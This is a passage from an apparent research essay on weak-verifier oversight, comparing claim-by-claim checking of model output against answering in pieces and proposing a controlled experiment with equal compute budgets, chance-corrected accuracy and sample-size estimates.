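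A citation can also make a claim easier to check. The verifier only has to check whether the cited passage says the placebo was dextrose in water, rather than find out whether it was. If the passage doesn't say so, the verifier can reject the claim and leave the author to find better evidence. This also causes more false alarms, because the verifier will reject true claims that are badly sourced or that rest on many small hints.

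The reply does not cover claims that something is absent. A single sentence can show that a trial used a placebo, but the verifier has to check the whole paper to show that the authors never mention side effects. If a claim comes without a citation, rejecting it as unsupported is also hard, because the verifier has to rule out every passage. Detecting that a summary leaves out an important result requires checking the whole paper too.

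A critic can help check a claim that a paper doesn't mention side effects by looking for a counterexample. If the critic points to a sentence about two patients who developed a rash, a weak verifier can easily confirm that the claim is false. But if the critic finds nothing, the claim could still be false, because the critic may have missed something. The general objection therefore limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Checking in pieces should be easier for claims that a short passage can settle, and the advantage shrinks as more of the source becomes relevant.

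### Putting the pieces back together

The fourth premise holds up well for the claims themselves. If a verifier judges every claim correctly, the weakest-link rule will combine the verdicts correctly, although it will still miss faults that lie between claims. Correct answers to subquestions don't guarantee a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and colleagues that models that answered every subquestion correctly still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also saw cases in which the subanswers supported more than one of the options, so the model still had to choose between them.

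Mistakes also spread less when checking in pieces than when answering in pieces. In the factored version that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested, a later subquestion could contain an earlier answer, so one wrong answer could make everything after it wrong. If a verifier misjudges the claim about the liquid in the placebo, that doesn't affect its verdict on the bottles. A list of verdicts that is mostly right is still useful, while an answer built on one wrong step may be useless.

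However, a simple rule does not make weak verdicts reliable. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), adding more weak verifiers and simply pooling their scores is not enough, because the scores are noisy, biased and poorly calibrated.

### What a fair comparison would need

No published experiment appears to give the same weak model the same sources and the same amount of computation for checking in pieces and for answering in pieces. Without that control, one method could look better simply because it uses more computation. Saunders and colleagues used the same models for writing and judging, but did not split either task. In one comparison with roughly equal computation, they found that revising a summary with the best of several critiques worked about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, but generating several revisions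 without critiques seemed to work better than either.

A fair test needs four conditions, all with the same model and sources: answering whole, answering in pieces, checking whole and checking in pieces. If A and C are the accuracies for answering and checking, two differences matter:

C(pieces) − A(pieces)

[C(pieces) − C(whole)] − [A(pieces) − A(whole)]

The first comparison shows whether checking in pieces is more accurate than answering in pieces. The second shows whether splitting helps checking more than it helps answering. Checking in pieces could be more accurate even if splitting added nothing, because checking may already have been easier.

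The accuracies also have to be comparable. Guessing gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right but almost no open questions. Davidson and colleagues deal with this for verification by subtracting the score of a verifier that always gives the more common answer. If a share α of the proposed answers is wrong, the corrected score is

accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

When one proposed answer in ten is wrong, a verifier with 90% accuracy therefore scores zero.

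A simpler solution would be to give both methods the same multiple-choice test. For each trial report, the researchers could prepare four descriptions of the placebo, one of them correct. The checking program would split all four into claims, check them and choose the description with the best verdicts. The answering program would write its own description first, then see the four and choose the closest. Guessing would score 25% with either method.

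The wrong descriptions would have to be realistic. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". Real mistakes by models of different strengths would be best, because Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the strength of the model that wrote the text affects how many mistakes a verifier catches.

Both programs would need the same budget. Suppose each of the four descriptions contains two claims, and the verifier compares every claim with five paragraphs. That makes 40 model calls, so the answering program should also get 40, which it could use to read more paragraphs or write several drafts. Since calls differ in length, the budget should be measured in tokens, including those used to split the text and search for evidence. The developers would also have to spend equal time improving each program, using papers that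 are not in the test.

The researchers should run the whole test twice. In the first run, the weak model would do everything, including the splitting and searching. In the second, people or a stronger model would prepare the subquestions, claims and passages for both methods. If checking did better than answering only in the second run, its advantage would depend on help that a weak overseer may not have. The researchers should also report false alarms and misses for individual claims, and count separately the descriptions that are wrong only because they omit something.

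Such a test would need far more items than the 20 placebo descriptions in *Iterated Decomposition*. If accuracy is around 70% in all four conditions and each condition uses different questions, the test would need about 2,600 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the benefit of splitting, or about 660 for a ten-point difference. Using the same questions in every condition would probably reduce these numbers.
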